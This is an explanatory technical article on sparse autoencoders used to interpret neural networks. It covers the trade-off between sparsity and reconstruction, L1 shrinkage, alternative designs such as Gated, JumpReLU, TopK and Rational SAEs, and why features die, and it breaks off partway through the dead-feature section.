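# The Sparsity-Reconstruction Trade-off in Sparse Autoencoders, and Whether Sparser Features Are More Specific

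## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it trades

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to copy the internal signals of another network while switching on only a few of its own hidden units for each input. Researchers use SAEs to interpret models whose internal signals they cannot read directly, including language models, image models, and models of proteins and single cells. Each hidden unit is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script. Whoever trains an SAE has to decide how many features can be active at once, and allowing fewer makes the copy less accurate.

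An SAE copies a neural network's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces and later layers use. A language model produces one list at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the list has 512 entries. multiDGD, a model of gene activity, represents each cell with 20 numbers. Each list is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and most of the theory of SAEs is about directions in that space.

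The individual entries of the vector, called neurons, are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and their leading explanation has been superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction instead of its own neuron. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any extra directions overlap with others, and activity along one affects the readings of those it overlaps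 with. This interference does little harm as long as few properties are present at a time. If this explanation is right, interpreting the network requires finding these directions rather than examining individual neurons.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and it was challenged in late 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that architectural problems and weak tools explain the famous polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons in language models contribute to the output, whereas most earlier work had studied what makes them fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied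 to Goodfire with measurements on 23 open models, finding that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them. If neurons turn out to be readable, SAEs would lose only part of their purpose, because many of them work on the residual stream, the running total to which a language model's layers add their results. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that there is little reason to expect single entries of the residual stream to be meaningful.

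### The network and its loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ goes in, and the encoder computes the feature activations

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of $W_e$ acts as the detector for one feature. The feature fires if $\mathbf{x}$, after subtraction of the offset $\mathbf{b}_d$, lies far enough along that row to overcome the feature's bias in $\mathbf{b}_e$. The decoder then builds the reconstruction:

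$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2 = 1.$$

Each column $\mathbf{d}_i$ of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature and has length 1. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation. The hidden layer is usually much larger than the input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

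Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both encoding and decoding, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Bricken and colleagues used two separate matrices and found that the encoder directions for similar features then point further apart, which reduces interference between them.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over the dataset $X$:

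$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1\Big).$$

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term is the L1 norm of the activations, which equals their sum because ReLU leaves none of them negative. The L1 coefficient λ sets how much reconstruction error is traded for a smaller sum. At λ = 0, the loss has no penalty for using every feature on every input, so a wide SAE could copy its input almost perfectly with meaningless features. But *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a high penalty loses information as it drives more activations to zero.

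The rule that every direction has length 1 prevents training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, training could double the length of every direction and halve every activation. This would halve the penalty but leave the reconstruction and the number of active features unchanged.

Researchers want to limit L0, the number of features active on an input, but they penalise the sum of the features' activations instead because L0 is hard to minimise directly. L0 changes only when a feature switches on or off, so a tiny change to the weights almost never alters it, and gradient descent, the standard training method, has no direction to move in. Searching for the sparsest combination exactly is also impractical because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

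L1 suits gradient descent much better. Its slope is the same for an activation of 0.01 as for one of 10, so the push towards zero does not fade as the activation shrinks. With a penalty on squared activations, the push would fade and leave many features slightly active. L1 also favours directions that match vectors the model produces. Because every direction has length 1, the activations that build a vector must sum to at least the vector's length, and they reach this minimum only if all the active directions point the same way. For a vector of length 1, a single feature pointing along it needs an activation of 1, while two perpendicular features, each 45 degrees off, need about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total.

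L1 only approximates L0. L0 counts each active feature once, however strongly it fires, while L1 grows with the strength of the activation. An L1 penalty therefore also reduces activations that should be large, a bias known as shrinkage. Some later designs avoid this bias. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) trace this idea to a 2014 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature a threshold and penalise L0 directly.

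Values of λ are not comparable across studies, so it is safer to compare L0. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the L1 term over features. A setup that sums both would need a different λ for the same balance between reconstruction and sparsity, and so would a model with larger activations.

### Width, live features and L0

Three counts describe an SAE's size or sparsity, and they are easy to confuse. Width is the number of features in the dictionary, which the researcher fixes before training. Live features are those that fire at least once on a stated evaluation set; the rest are dead. Measured L0 is the average number of features active per input.

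Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, trained an SAE with 10,000 features and λ = 0.001 on multiDGD's 20-number summaries of human bone marrow cells. Of these features, 5,318 were live, and an average of 185.7 fired per cell. Across three random seeds, the number of dead features averaged 4,659 with a standard error of about 10, so the split between live and dead features was consistent across training runs.

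At an L0 of 186, the SAE describes a cell with more than nine times as many active features as the 20 numbers it takes as input. This is sparse only relative to the size of its dictionary, so any gain has to come from the features being easier to understand than the input numbers.

A low L0 also doesn't prove that an SAE has found many selective features. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) warned in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* that a network can also become sparse because most of its units are dead. Schuster's SAE would have had practically the same L0 if it had kept only 186 live features and fired all of them on every cell.

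Dividing L0 by the number of live features gives the share of inputs on which the average live feature fires, which is 3.5% for Schuster's SAE. A sparser SAE therefore does not necessarily have more selective features. If a larger λ halved both L0 and the number of live features, the average live feature would fire as often as before.

The number of features counted as live also depends on the evaluation set. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features that fire on roughly one token in ten million. Most of these would look dead in a sample of a million tokens because they would never fire.

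### Measuring reconstruction

Squared error on its own is hard to interpret, because it grows with the scale of the activations. The usual remedy is to divide by their variance, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} \|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2},$$

with $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 is a perfect copy. At 1, the SAE does no better than a device that outputs the average every time. Some papers report explained variance or R² instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

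FVU treats all variance alike, although a model may ignore a direction that varies a lot and depend on one that hardly varies. For language models there is a more direct test. Researchers put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activations and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They often express the result as loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

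Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with those activations set to zero. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, with 4,096 features, recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They regard these percentages as overestimates because zeroing a whole layer may be an especially bad baseline, which makes almost any reconstruction look good by comparison.

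The raw increase in loss can look worse. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 25 to 40, which means the loss rose by about 0.47.

### From sparse coding to language models

The loss is much older than the models that SAEs are now used to interpret. In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding with an overcomplete dictionary as a strategy that the visual cortex might use. As Arpit and colleagues formulate it, sparse coding minimises the same two terms, squared error plus an L1 penalty, but solves for each data point's activations separately. The problem is convex in the activations when the dictionary is fixed, and convex in the dictionary when the activations are fixed, so the usual method alternates between optimising the two. An SAE replaces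 the optimisation for each input with a single pass through an encoder, which takes less computation but gives a cruder result.

Bricken and colleagues chose the cruder method because it could handle their 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure in the activations that the language model itself cannot access.

Early SAEs, from about 2011 to 2014, were applied to images and found features such as edges. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a language model's residual stream. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then tried using SAEs to undo superposition, and described the work in an interim report. The two studies that prompted the current research on SAEs followed in the autumn of 2023.

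Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two Pythia models. One language model wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it, and another used only the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. These predictions were more accurate for SAE features than for single entries of the residual stream or directions from standard statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in deeper layers and nearly vanished in the last. Bricken and colleagues examined individual features closely in a one-layer model. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The feature is therefore highly specific, meaning that the concept is usually present when the feature fires. It is less sensitive, meaning that it fires less reliably when the concept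 is present. It misses some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature fires.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained a series of SAEs with different values of λ and plotted the number of active features against the unexplained variance. The curve was smooth and no value of λ stood out, which they took as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition. So λ is a matter of choice. The remaining questions are how much a larger λ worsens reconstruction and reduces the number of live features, and whether it makes features more specific, so that a feature in a sparser SAE fires more exclusively on one concept.

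Earlier experiments gave Bricken and colleagues reason to doubt the common assumption that an SAE limited to a few active features per input needs features with definite meanings. They had trained language models so sparse that typically one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and a model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. This result depends on the loss that language models use for prediction. SAEs minimise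 squared error instead, and Bricken and colleagues expect that to create less pressure towards polysemanticity.

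## How the L1 penalty costs reconstruction quality

An L1 penalty worsens reconstruction by making active features fire too weakly to reconstruct the input accurately, and by switching off features that would otherwise have fired only weakly. A single feature is enough to show both effects and calculate their size.

### The loss for one feature

Suppose an activation vector lies exactly along one feature's direction and has length $x$. The direction has length 1, so a feature activation of $f$ gives a reconstruction of length $f$, and the loss is

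$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0.$$

The slope of this loss is $-2(x - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than λ/2, that value is negative and ReLU rules it out. The loss then rises with $f$ from the start, so the best activation is zero. One formula covers both cases:

$$f = \max\left(0,\; x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

The penalty lowers every active feature by λ/2 and sets every feature weaker than λ/2 to zero, which statisticians call soft thresholding. For a feature of strength $x$, the squared error is λ²/4 if it stays active and $x^2$ if it is set to zero. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give the example of a feature of strength 1 with λ = 1. The activation that minimizes the loss is then 1/2, even though an activation of 1 would reconstruct the feature perfectly.

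The formula does not depend on how often the feature occurs, because when the feature is absent, the correct activation is zero, which adds nothing to the loss. But a feature whose strength never exceeds λ/2 never fires, so the L1 penalty can also produce dead features.

The offset is λ/2 when the loss sums the squared error over the entries of the vector. If the loss averages over the $d$ entries instead, the error term is divided by $d$ and the offset grows to λd/2.

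### A worked example with three features

Now let the activation vector be the sum of three perpendicular features with strengths 2, 0.8 and 0.3. Because they are perpendicular, the squared error splits into one term per feature, and the formula applies to each feature separately.

| λ | Activations | L0 | Error from shrinkage | Error from omission | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
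| 0.2 | 1.9, 0.7, 0.2 | 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.5, 0.3, 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.73 |

At λ = 2, the SAE's total squared error is 1.73, which is 37% of the vector's squared length of 4.73. The two silent features account for 0.73 of the error, and any SAE that uses only one feature with these directions would have at least that much. The other 1.00 comes from shrinkage, because the remaining feature fires at 1 instead of 2. Restoring it to 2 would remove that 1.00 and leave L0 unchanged. At λ = 1, shrinkage accounts for 85% of the error.

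In a real SAE the directions overlap, so one feature's activation affects the best value for others and the formula is only approximate.

The formula also depends on the rule that every direction has length 1. With a direction of length $a$, the reconstruction would fall short by λ/(2$a$) instead of λ/2, so training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative from Tom Conerly and colleagues, which multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Lengthening a direction and shrinking its activation to match then leaves the penalty unchanged.

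### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

Robert Tibshirani described the shrinkage problem with L1 penalties in a 1996 paper, and Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey pointed it out in SAEs in 2024, according to *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

Six SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, one for the residual stream after each layer, show how large the effect can be. Each had 2,048 features, with between 13 and 81 active per token. The reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors in the first five layers, and 99.5% as long in the last. These SAEs had λ = 0.002 and a loss that averaged the error over 512 entries, so the one-feature formula predicts that each activation falls short by 0.002 × 512 / 2, or about 0.51.

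One repair is to multiply each feature's activation by a separate constant, learned after the main training with the penalty removed and all other parameters frozen. The same features fire as before, but at different strengths. On Pythia-70M, this lowered the squared error by 6% on average and removed 16% of the extra perplexity that the SAEs caused. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. Retraining the encoder made the SAEs far less sparse, because nothing then limited L0.

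The learned constants only partly fit the formula. Weaker features needed larger multipliers, as expected if every feature loses a fixed amount. But features that fire often also needed larger multipliers than rare ones, even though the formula doesn't include frequency.

Comparing lengths also overstates shrinkage, because a reconstruction that leaves features out is shorter even if the remaining ones fire at full strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a different measure, the relative reconstruction bias:

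$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}\big]}.$$

Dividing all the reconstructions by γ gives the lowest squared error possible from rescaling them by a single factor. A γ of 1 means rescaling would not help, and a γ below 1 means the reconstructions are too short. In the three-feature example at λ = 1, γ is 2.34/3.24, or 0.72. If the two active features fired at full strength, γ would be 1, even though the third feature would still be missing.

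### Tracing and reading a frontier

To measure how much reconstruction quality drops as sparsity increases, researchers train a series of SAEs that differ only in λ. Each SAE gives one point on a plot of reconstruction quality against L0, and the sparsity-reconstruction frontier runs through the best of these points.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues list such a sweep in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their study. It covers the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open language model from Google. As λ fell from 0.00009 to 0.00001, L0 rose from 10.8 to 329.7 and loss recovered rose from 69.0% to 96.6%. Loss recovered increased by about 21 percentage points between 11 and 50 active features, but by only 7 more between 50 and 330. Shrinkage eased but never disappeared, with γ rising from 0.72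 to 0.90.

A frontier plot shows which method reconstructs better at a given L0 and which needs fewer active features to reach a given reconstruction quality. These comparisons are fair only if the SAEs have similar widths or training budgets, because a wider dictionary usually reconstructs better at the same L0.

Some SAEs fall short of the frontier. In the three-feature example, λ = 1 and λ = 0.6 leave the same two features active, but the error is 0.59 with λ = 1 and 0.27 with λ = 0.6, so the frontier at L0 = 2 is at 0.27. Real training runs can fall further short. On the residual stream at layer 6 of Gemma-7B, one SAE had an L0 of 25.4 and recovered 97.9% of the loss, while another with a smaller λ had an L0 of 29.8 and recovered 91.3%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute such irregularities to difficulties in training.

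L0 can also make ReLU SAEs look worse than they are, because they tend to have many very weak activations that count in full towards L0 but add little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that pruning these activations might close some of the gap between ReLU SAEs and newer designs.

### Gated SAEs

In a ReLU SAE, a single number determines both whether a feature fires and how strongly. The L1 penalty can only keep the SAE sparse by reducing that number, so it also weakens the features that remain active. In 2024, researchers introduced several designs that determine whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires.

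A Gated SAE computes them in different parts of the encoder:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi} = W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}, \qquad
\mathbf{f} = \mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi} > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

The gate $\mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi} > 0]$ is 1 for features that may fire and 0 for the rest. The ReLU term sets how strongly each feature fires, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is a positive multiple of the corresponding row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, so the design adds only two parameters per feature.

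The gate jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient descent cannot train it directly. The loss instead penalises the positive part of $\boldsymbol{\pi}$:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi})\|_1 + \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\|_2^2.$$

If the gate received only the penalty, training would not push it to open for useful features. The last term therefore trains the positive gate values to reconstruct the input too. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that this term cannot change the feature directions. The penalty does not apply to the feature strengths.

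On the same Gemma-7B attention output, the Gated SAEs did better than the ReLU SAEs throughout the range below, with an equal or lower L0 in every row.

| ReLU with L1: L0 | Loss recovered | Gated: L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | 69.0% | 10.1 | 84.0% |
| 18.7 | 78.4% | 18.7 | 86.6% |
| 50.3 | 89.5% | 39.7 | 91.0% |
| 97.3 | 92.5% | 89.1 | 94.4% |

At an L0 of 18.7, γ was 0.76 for the ReLU SAE and 1.02 for the Gated SAE, so the gate removed the shrinkage. The ReLU SAE needed 32.6 active features to recover about 86% of the loss, while the Gated SAE needed 14.8. The ReLU SAEs also had 50% wider dictionaries, to compensate for the extra computation used to train a Gated SAE.

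These percentages make the difference look larger than its effect on the model's loss. Setting this attention output to zero raises Gemma-7B's loss from 2.5426 to 2.5726, so the gap between 78.4% and 86.6% is a loss difference of only 0.0025. The ranking still holds, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the same advantage at nearly every place they tested in three language models.

### JumpReLU and TopK

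A Gated SAE with shared rows is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold for each feature. JumpReLU SAEs use this simpler form directly. If $z$ is the encoder's output for a feature before any cut-off (its pre-activation), then

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The advantage of a threshold over ReLU is clearest when the encoder's pre-activations are noisy. A feature's pre-activation may be slightly positive on inputs where its concept is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them, but it also lowers the correct activations by the same amount. A threshold sets the weak activations to zero without changing the strong ones.

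The loss penalises L0 itself:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_0.$$

For a single feature of strength $x$, activating adds λ to the loss and staying at zero adds $x^2$. The loss is therefore lowest if the feature activates at full strength when $x^2$ exceeds λ and stays at zero otherwise. In the three-feature example, any λ between 0.09 and 0.64 keeps the two stronger features at 2 and 0.8. The error is 0.09, compared with 0.27 for the best L1 setting with two active features.

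L0 gives gradient descent no slope to follow on any single input, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold always cuts off a few more activations somewhere in the data. Its slope for feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\,\big|\,z_i=\theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

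The expectation measures how much the squared error grows when the feature stops firing on inputs at the threshold. λ is the reduction in the penalty from switching the feature off there, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. The threshold rises while this reduction exceeds the added error. In practice, training estimates this slope from inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. The penalty gives the other weights no gradient, so they learn only to reconstruct.

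TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest pre-activations, need no λ, and their loss is the squared error alone:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2.$$

The researcher sets L0 directly and traces the frontier by varying $k$. But every input gets exactly $k$ features, whether it is simple or complicated. Gao and colleagues think this is probably not the best use of the features and would prefer to limit only the average number per input.

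They compared the designs on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. With 32,768 features, TopK had lower squared error than ReLU at equal L0 and about the same error as Gated. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs of about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, using three kinds of activation at each of three layers. At equal L0, replacing the activations with JumpReLU reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than using Gated reconstructions, and no more than using TopK ones.

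By the middle of 2024, the plain L1 design had fallen behind newer designs on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, and the newer designs were close to one another. A better frontier doesn't guarantee better features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every input perfectly while activating only one meaningless feature at a time.

### How much of the gap is shrinkage

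In two tests, correcting the activation strengths of a ReLU SAE did not make it reconstruct as well as the newer designs, so weakening activations is not the only way L1 harms reconstruction.

Gao and colleagues froze each SAE's decoder and its choice of active features on every input, then searched for the activation strengths that gave the lowest squared error. In ReLU SAEs, the best strengths were higher on average than the originals, as expected if the L1 penalty shrinks activations. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and went up about as often as down. But the correction closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs.

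Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each feature's strength. This removed the shrinkage and gave the SAE the same form as a Gated SAE, but recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. The rest must come from differences in the directions the two SAEs learn.

A further experiment suggests that a strong penalty can also damage the dictionary. The researchers replaced the encoders with a slower, more powerful search that chose features from each decoder, so they could test any dictionary at any L0. For ReLU SAEs, dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 usually gave better reconstructions than those trained at about 10, even when the search could use only 10 features. The researchers caution that this may partly reflect the many weak activations that inflate a ReLU SAE's L0. If the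 result holds, an SAE trained with a large λ reconstructs worse partly because its directions are worse, and adjusting feature strengths cannot fix that.

### Learning the shape of the activation function

More recent work lets training choose the activation function. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace ReLU with a ratio of two polynomials, cut off at zero:

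$$f = C_{\text{out}}\max\!\left(0,\ r\!\left(\frac{z}{C_{\text{in}}}\right)\right), \qquad r(t)=\frac{a_0 + a_1t + \dots + a_9t^9}{1+|b_1||t|+\dots+|b_8||t|^8}.$$

The denominator is never below 1, so the function stays finite. All features share the same coefficients, and the change adds only 20 numbers to the whole SAE. The function is exactly ReLU when $a_1 = 1$, the other coefficients are zero, and the scales are equal. A Rational SAE can therefore always match the best ReLU SAE at the same L0. Yin and colleagues also prove an advantage over JumpReLU, and over TopK at large enough $k$, but those proofs need further assumptions about the errors these SAEs leave.

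They started from published SAEs and continued training them with the new function, holding L0 nearly constant. The squared error of a ReLU SAE fell by 75% on Pythia-160M, 69% on Gemma-2-2B and 3% on GPT-2 small. The error of JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on the Pythia and Gemma models fell by only 1% to 13%.

The SAEs that improved most were hardly sparse. The Pythia-160M SAE had an L0 of 501 for a residual stream of 768 entries, and the Gemma-2-2B SAE had an L0 of 1,272. In narrower SAEs on Pythia-160M, the error fell by 63% at an L0 of about 336 but by only 25% at about 40. The GPT-2 SAE, which improved least, had an L0 of 51.

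Extra training does not explain the improvement. As a control, Yin and colleagues ran the same procedure on a ReLU SAE with an L0 of about 122 but kept the activation function fixed. The squared error fell only from 0.0260 to 0.0254, compared with 0.0169 when the function could change. Starting from ReLU, the function developed a smooth but steep rise near zero, so that features activate at a substantial strength, similar to the jump built into JumpReLU. The result supports the earlier diagnosis that much of a ReLU SAE's error comes from how it converts pre-activations into activations. Yin and colleagues hardly examined the features themselves, so the result does not show whether lower error makes them easier to interpret.

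### What L1 gives in return

In some models, the L1 penalty also makes the most important features far more consistent across training runs, a benefit that frontier plots do not show.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. They ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a top-50 feature as having a counterpart if another run contained a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. For five of their eight comparison models, the table gives the average share of top-50 features with a counterpart and the share of activation variance that lies along the most variable direction.

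| Model | Variance in top direction | TopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

Across all eight models, ReLU SAEs with L1 shared 95% to 100% of their top features. The other designs varied widely, and one Gated run on Qwen failed to train properly. The low figures come mostly from models with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions. These values put nearly all the variance along one direction.

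An SAE can reproduce that direction with one feature that points along it, or with several features that point partly along it and whose sideways parts cancel out. Under TopK, both solutions are equally good if they fit within the limit of $k$ features, so different runs arrive at different combinations. An L1 penalty favours the single aligned feature because it needs less total activation than, for example, two features at 45 degrees to the direction.

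To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The share of top features that recurred across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%. So at least in this case, features became more consistent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, but they were now mostly the same across runs.

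The pressure on activation strength that causes shrinkage also makes the top features reproducible. Gated SAEs avoid shrinkage by penalising the gate and not the activation strengths. On GPT-2, their top features recurred only 11% of the time, but adding a penalty on the strengths raised this to 98%. Delisle and Tan tested a weaker version of that penalty. The top features recurred 89% of the time when it could adjust only the parameters that set strength, but 10% when it could act only through the encoder weights shared with the gate.

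Massive activations distort measurements of reconstruction as well. If a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE copies that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{FVU outside that direction} \approx \frac{\text{total FVU}}{1-w_1}.$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, TopK SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A frontier plotted with total FVU could therefore look excellent despite large errors in everything else the model represents. Normalising the activations first greatly reduces the problem. For OpenAI's published GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total FVU on raw activations and 1.03 times on normalised ones.

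Delisle and Tan also tested a remedy that doesn't rely on L1. They removed the dominant direction before training TopK SAEs and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred across runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the error in the rest of the activation also fell. Across the whole dictionary, though, only 44–68% of features had a counterpart in another run.

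## Why a stronger penalty leaves fewer live features

A larger λ usually leaves fewer live features because the penalty can keep a feature from firing on any input, and a feature that never fires stops learning. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE that Anthropic trained on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, in which only 12 million of 34 million features were live. In their own tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of features died when they did nothing to prevent it. The L1 penalty isn't the only cause, however, since those GPT-2 SAEs used TopK, which has no such penalty, and in some models most features are dead before training begins.

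### How a feature gets stuck

After each input, gradient descent adjusts a feature's encoder row $\mathbf{w}_i$ using the slope

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = \mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]\,\big(\lambda - 2\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\big)\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d),$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's pre-activation. The large bracket determines whether the activation rises or falls. It rises if the part of the reconstruction error that lies along the feature's direction exceeds λ/2, and falls otherwise. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]$ is 1 when the feature fires and 0 when it doesn't.

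Suppose training pushes a feature's pre-activation below zero on every input. The indicator is then always 0, so the encoder row and bias stop changing. The decoder direction also stops changing, because its gradient is proportional to the feature's activation. The feature stays inactive even if a slightly higher bias would make it useful, because the gradient doesn't reflect what would happen if the feature fired.

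A dead feature can become active again only if another part of the SAE changes. In a ReLU SAE, that part is the offset $\mathbf{b}_d$, which all features share. In a TopK SAE, a feature with a positive pre-activation can also return if stronger features weaken enough for it to enter the top $k$.

### Why rarity alone does not kill a feature

Consider synthetic data with a ground-truth feature, a direction that researchers plant so that an SAE can recover it. Suppose it appears on a share $p$ of inputs with strength $x$, at right angles to everything else. An SAE feature that points along it and fires with activation $f$ contributes an average loss of

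$$p\,\big[(x-f)^2 + \lambda f\big].$$

The frequency $p$ multiplies the whole expression, so it has no effect on the best value of $f$, which is still $x - \lambda/2$ if that is positive. Compared with staying silent, firing at this value lowers the average loss by

$$p\left(x-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

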